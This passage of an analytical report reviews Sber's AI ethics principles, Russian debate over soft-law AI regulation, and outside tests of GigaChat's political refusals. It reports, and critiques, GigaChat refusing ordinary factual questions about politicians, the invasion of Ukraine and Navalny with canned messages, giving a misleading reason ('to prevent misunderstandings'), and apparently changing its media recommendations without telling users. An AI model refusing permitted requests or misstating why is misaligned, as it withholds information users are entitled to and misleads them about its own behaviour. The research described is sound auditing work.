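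**Explainable AI.** Sber has a fairly good case on this principle. The GigaChat team describes the design of its open models, the sources of their data and even the learning rate at each stage of training. One of these models consists partly of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses which ones process each piece of text. The team found that different subjects, such as sport, cooking and biology, activated different experts, and that it could make the model write about sport by favouring the sports experts. This gives engineers some insight into how the model works, but it would not explain to a user why the chatbot refused a question. The filter's rules would be more useful for that, but Sber does not disclose them.

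**Reliable AI.** Sber promises "stable and reliable" operation, but the evidence consists of benchmark scores. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.723 on RUBQ, a test of factual questions in Russian, so it made many mistakes. ITWeb reports that GigaChat 4 checks its work and corrects errors, but doesn't say how often it fails at tasks lasting several hours, which matters most to users who leave the model working in the background.

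The **responsible AI** principle focuses on customers and employees, but Kandinsky can affect people who are neither. Version 6.5 accurately copies facial features from photographs and can place several people from different photographs in one video, with speech. In its announcement, Sber doesn't describe any check that the people in the photographs have agreed to this, or any way for them to complain.

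**Fair AI.** The GigaChat team warns that web data may introduce stereotypes and biases and calls thorough evaluation crucial, but its paper reports no bias test. The web data for the open models was about 64% English and 26% Russian, with Kazakh and Uzbek together below 0.06%. The team wanted its system for splitting text to support both languages, but with so little training text, the models may well serve Kazakh and Uzbek speakers worse. For most Sber customers, fairness matters more in lending than in a chatbot, but none of these documents covers the models that decide on their loans.

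## What outside researchers have found

In *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022), Papyshev and Yarime argue that Russia's voluntary AI rules were a favour to its technology companies. They interviewed 50 policymakers, company representatives and academics in the country. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can be sure how AI will affect society, so many governments avoid strict rules and rely on ethical principles.
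2. In Russia these principles are unenforceable, and the industry applies them to itself.
3. Large Russian technology companies strongly influenced this arrangement. They saw a chance to avoid oversight by washing concrete measures out of the policy.
4. The government had its own reason to agree, because it wanted to protect the local IT sector from sanctions and was lifting regulatory barriers for local companies.
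5. Self-regulation was therefore a "regulatory gift", a policy that suits the companies it is supposed to restrain. The government gave it deliberately, believing that the public would gain more from local innovation than from consumer protection.
6. The gift can still harm the public, because it gives companies an opportunity for ethics washing.

The wording of the rules supports the claim that they are unenforceable, since neither the national Code nor the Sber principles include a penalty that an outsider could invoke. There is also good evidence of the industry's influence, because its own association led the drafting of the Code. It is harder to tell how much the lobbying mattered, because a government that already wanted light rules to help local companies might have chosen them without any pressure. Interviews can show how the participants understood the policy, but not what would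 have happened if the companies had stayed out.

The study also predates GigaChat and the binding 2026 law on large models, so "unenforceable" no longer describes all of Russia's AI rules. The law still resembles the gift that Papyshev and Yarime describe in other respects, such as the dropped liability rules and the access to state data. But this doesn't show that Sber or any other company asked for those terms.

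### The case for soft law and its Russian critics

Uncertainty about AI is also the best argument for soft law, because a legislator who cannot foresee how people will use a technology may ban something useful and miss something dangerous. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, make this case in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*. They argue that no single law could currently cover so many technologies, and that trying to write one would hold back development. Principles let the state set a general direction while organisations work out the details in their internal rules.

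They want Russia to go further by building up the law gradually, using technical standards and "experimental legal regimes", which let companies try out a technology under controlled conditions before lawmakers settle the rules. This is a sensible way to learn, but 13 of the 16 trials they count concern driverless vehicles, so lawmakers will learn little from them about chatbots or lending.

Buryaga and colleagues point out that other countries have also preferred principles to a statute, including the United Kingdom in its 2023 White Paper. The comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because the British plan relied on existing regulators to adapt the principles to fields such as transport and finance, while Russia's Code relies on a Commission on which Sberbank and other signatories have seats.

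Their summary also makes the Code sound stricter than it is. They write that it prohibits discrimination of any kind and that people should always know when they are in contact with AI, but clauses 1.4 and 2.5 are much narrower. Soft law would be easier to defend if the Code contained the rules they describe.

Other Russian writers disagree about whether the country has too little AI ethics or too much. Pomozova and Litvak (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, call Russia's ethical regulation of AI "unimpressive so far". They write that Russia started later than the United States, the EU and China, and that its documents are more reactive than proactive. They worry mainly about Russia's influence on international debates, and they recommend working with foreign experts rather than adding penalties.

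They also quote the statement in Russia's national AI strategy that the spread of ethical norms "should not hinder the pace of development and implementation of AI solutions". This is good evidence for one of Papyshev and Yarime's claims, because the government puts development first in it. It doesn't show that the choice was wrong, since a country under sanctions may reasonably fear having no competitive AI industry to regulate.

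An editorial in Nezavisimaya Gazeta (2024), a Moscow daily, by contrast called the subject of the rules "quite amorphous" and warned that ethical pressure at this stage could make Russia fall behind. It recalled the late 1940s, when Soviet ideologues fought geneticists. It also quoted Sergei Markov, a developer of GigaChat, who thinks that trying to restrict or prohibit AI development could be riskier than a dangerous superintelligence.

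These are arguments against bans, and the national Code bans very little. They are even weaker as objections to modest checks on systems already in use. A model that decides on loans is clearly defined, and a bank can test it for bias without slowing other research.

Ethics washing is the hardest of Papyshev and Yarime's claims to apply to Sber. Weak rules do create an opportunity for it, as they argue, but to show that a particular company used that opportunity, a researcher would have to compare the company's promises with what its systems do. Outsiders can't access Sber's lending models, but anyone can question its chatbot.

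### How often GigaChat refused to answer

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) at Ghent University gave 14 models the request "Tell me about [Person X]" for 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists and other political figures. Each person had a Wikipedia article in all six official UN languages, so the models had plenty of public text to learn from. The team asked each model in each of those languages it supported and kept 156,486 responses.

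Another language model then compared each response with Wikipedia and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal. The team divided the refusals into three types. Error refusals are technical error messages. Canned refusals are fixed messages, which the team recognised because the same text came back for many people. The team called all other refusals generated, assuming the model had written them itself.

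Only 3.3% of all responses were refusals, but the two Russian models refused far more often. The table gives the percentage of requests that selected models refused. The birthplace columns combine all the languages in which the team questioned each model.

| Model | Asked in Russian | About people born in Russia | About people born in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat Max Preview | 33.5 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
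| YandexGPT 4 Lite | 27.0 | 30.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (default filters) | 3.4 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The team questioned GigaChat only in Russian and English. It refused 7.5% of the time in English and was more than four times as likely to refuse questions about the same people in Russian. The 38.1% refusal rate for people born in Russia averages both languages, and the rate in Russian alone was probably higher.

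A lack of information is unlikely to explain GigaChat's refusals. Almost all of them were canned, including 33.2 percentage points of the 33.5% refusal rate in Russian. When a model lacks information about someone, its replies usually either state this in varying words or contain an invented biography. An identical message for many different people suggests a filter that is triggered when a question or answer touches a listed subject. It may be an earlier version of the "censorship filter" that the GigaChat team mentions without describing its rules.

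The filter extended beyond Russian politics. GigaChat refused 28.8% of requests about people born in Africa and 24.1% of those about people born in Latin America. These refusals may partly reflect general caution about politics, with extra caution about Russia.

When GigaChat did answer, it left out little. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model didn't mention something that at least 80% of the models did, such as an accusation of war crimes. In English, the models agreed on at least one accusation of a crime for 47 people born in Russia. GigaChat omitted an agreed accusation for 8.5% of them, the same share as Claude, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4o. An appendix to the paper shows that GigaChat's answers were also about twice as long as YandexGPT's, which leaves more room for unwelcome facts.

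The 8.5% omission rate counts in Sber's favour, but less than it seems to. It represents four of 47 people, and it covers only those GigaChat gave answers about. If the filter had already removed the most sensitive names, the remaining answers would look fairly complete anyway.

### What the refusal rates cannot show

Noels and colleagues use the word "censorship" without claiming that anyone intended it, because a refusal rate does not show why a developer installed a filter. Their birthplace groups are also crude. The people born in Russia may include both ministers and opponents of the government, so the 38.1% could come from a filter meant to protect officials, silence their critics, or avoid discussing either. Sber has since replaced the model several times, and the refusal rate may have changed considerably.

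In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed a better way to find out what a filter is for. They gave ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community, whose models anyone can download, the same request and changed only the country to China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. Requests that would help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government, were refused more often than requests that merely expressed an opinion.

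Liu and colleagues consider refusal rates alone an incomplete measure of political control, partly because the strictest models were not the hardest to trick. A researcher could adapt their method to GigaChat by asking it to write a leaflet for a peaceful rally in Kazan, then for the same rally in Lyon and in a fictional city. If it refused to write only the Kazan leaflet, general caution would not explain the refusal well.

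### What users saw

In January 2025 Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet that the authorities have banned as "undesirable", tested GigaChat on several sensitive subjects. It published the results in *Certain topics are temporarily restricted* (2025), which it describes as unscientific. When asked what happened on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, GigaChat replied that discussion of certain topics was "temporarily restricted" to prevent misunderstandings. It gave the same reply about the death of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny and about Russia's political system. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek answered questions in Russian on all three subjects.

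GigaChat was less consistent about China. It refused to describe the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square, but when Meduza asked about the famous photograph of a man facing tanks there, it explained that soldiers had killed numerous civilians. It then refused to give a death toll. This looks like a filter reacting to particular words or phrases, and the inconsistency is hard to reconcile with the "predictability" that Sber strives for under its explainable AI principle.

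The evidence on transparency is mixed. A canned refusal at least lets the user know that something is missing, whereas a reader may never notice a silent omission. One refusal message invited the user to contact support and promised a review within 24 hours, which goes further than the responsible AI principle. But the messages did not identify the rule the question had broken or explain why an account of the invasion would cause a misunderstanding.

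GigaChat's media recommendations changed in August 2025, when it was already built into the state-backed messenger Max. It had been recommending media that the authorities label "foreign agents" or "undesirable". According to Meduza's *Commitment to providing facts without bias* (2025), a pro-war blogger and a journalist from the state broadcaster RT drew attention to this. The news site The Bell got similar recommendations, but a day later it found that GigaChat was suggesting state-controlled agencies such as TASS instead. Chatbots vary their answers, so a few conversations do not prove that Sber intervened, but the timing makes it likely. A user who asked only on the second day would have had no sign that the list had changed.

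The law may explain much of this behaviour. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential Human Rights Council, complained that the Yandex and VK assistants would not answer questions about the massacre in Bucha or the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, while ChatGPT had given him both sides. Yandex's Alexander Krainov hinted in response that an answer the Kremlin considered wrong could lead to criminal prosecution, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. Sber is subject to the same law, and its reliable AI principle supports only lawful uses of AI, so Sber could argue that the refusals follow its principles.

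That defence works better for the refusals than for the way GigaChat explains them. If the reason is legal, it is misleading to say the refusals are "to prevent misunderstandings". People who ask in Russian, the language of GigaChat's main market, also get less from it than people who ask in English, which is hard to reconcile with the fair AI principle's "level playing field". However, Sber may have been thinking of loan applicants or business partners rather than people asking political questions.

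### Later models and international ratings

There is much less outside evidence on newer versions of GigaChat. A user of the online forum LessWrong, iva, ran a quick check of GigaChat 3 with 21 questions that are politically sensitive in Russia. The model refused three questions in Russian and two in English, and three of its Russian answers had a pro-Russian slant. GPT-4o also gave three slanted answers in Russian, while 19 of the Chinese model Qwen's 21 answers to a matching set of questions about China were slanted.

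On these few questions, GigaChat 3 was about as slanted as an American model. But iva used Claude to write the questions and judge the answers. The test also used a copy of GigaChat run from its published weights, probably without the filter that Sber applies to its own service, so the result is better evidence of what the model learned in training than of what Sber's customers see. Putting the same questions to a downloaded copy and to Sber's API could separate the two. If only the API refused to answer, the restrictions would be in Sber's service and would not apply to companies running their own copies.

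No independent safety test of GigaChat 4 is publicly known. The GigaChat team submitted the MERA scores for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, including 0.879 on a test about hate speech, so those scores do not count as an independent test.

The main international ratings do not include Sber. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety practices of nine companies, including three from China and the French company Mistral but none from Russia. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 other companies. A company does not have to cooperate to be included. The Stanford team prepared the reports on six of the 13 itself and could do the same for Sber, which publishes a fair amount about its open models.

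Even a recent study of political refusals tested no Russian model. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, put identical political prompts about ten countries to ten models, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Russia was not among the study's five examples of countries with restrictive speech laws. Some American models behaved as though these countries' restrictions applied to users elsewhere, even though the researchers were asking from Australia. A chatbot can follow a state's limits on speech even if its developer is based in another country, so GigaChat's refusals alone do not prove that the Russian government ordered them.
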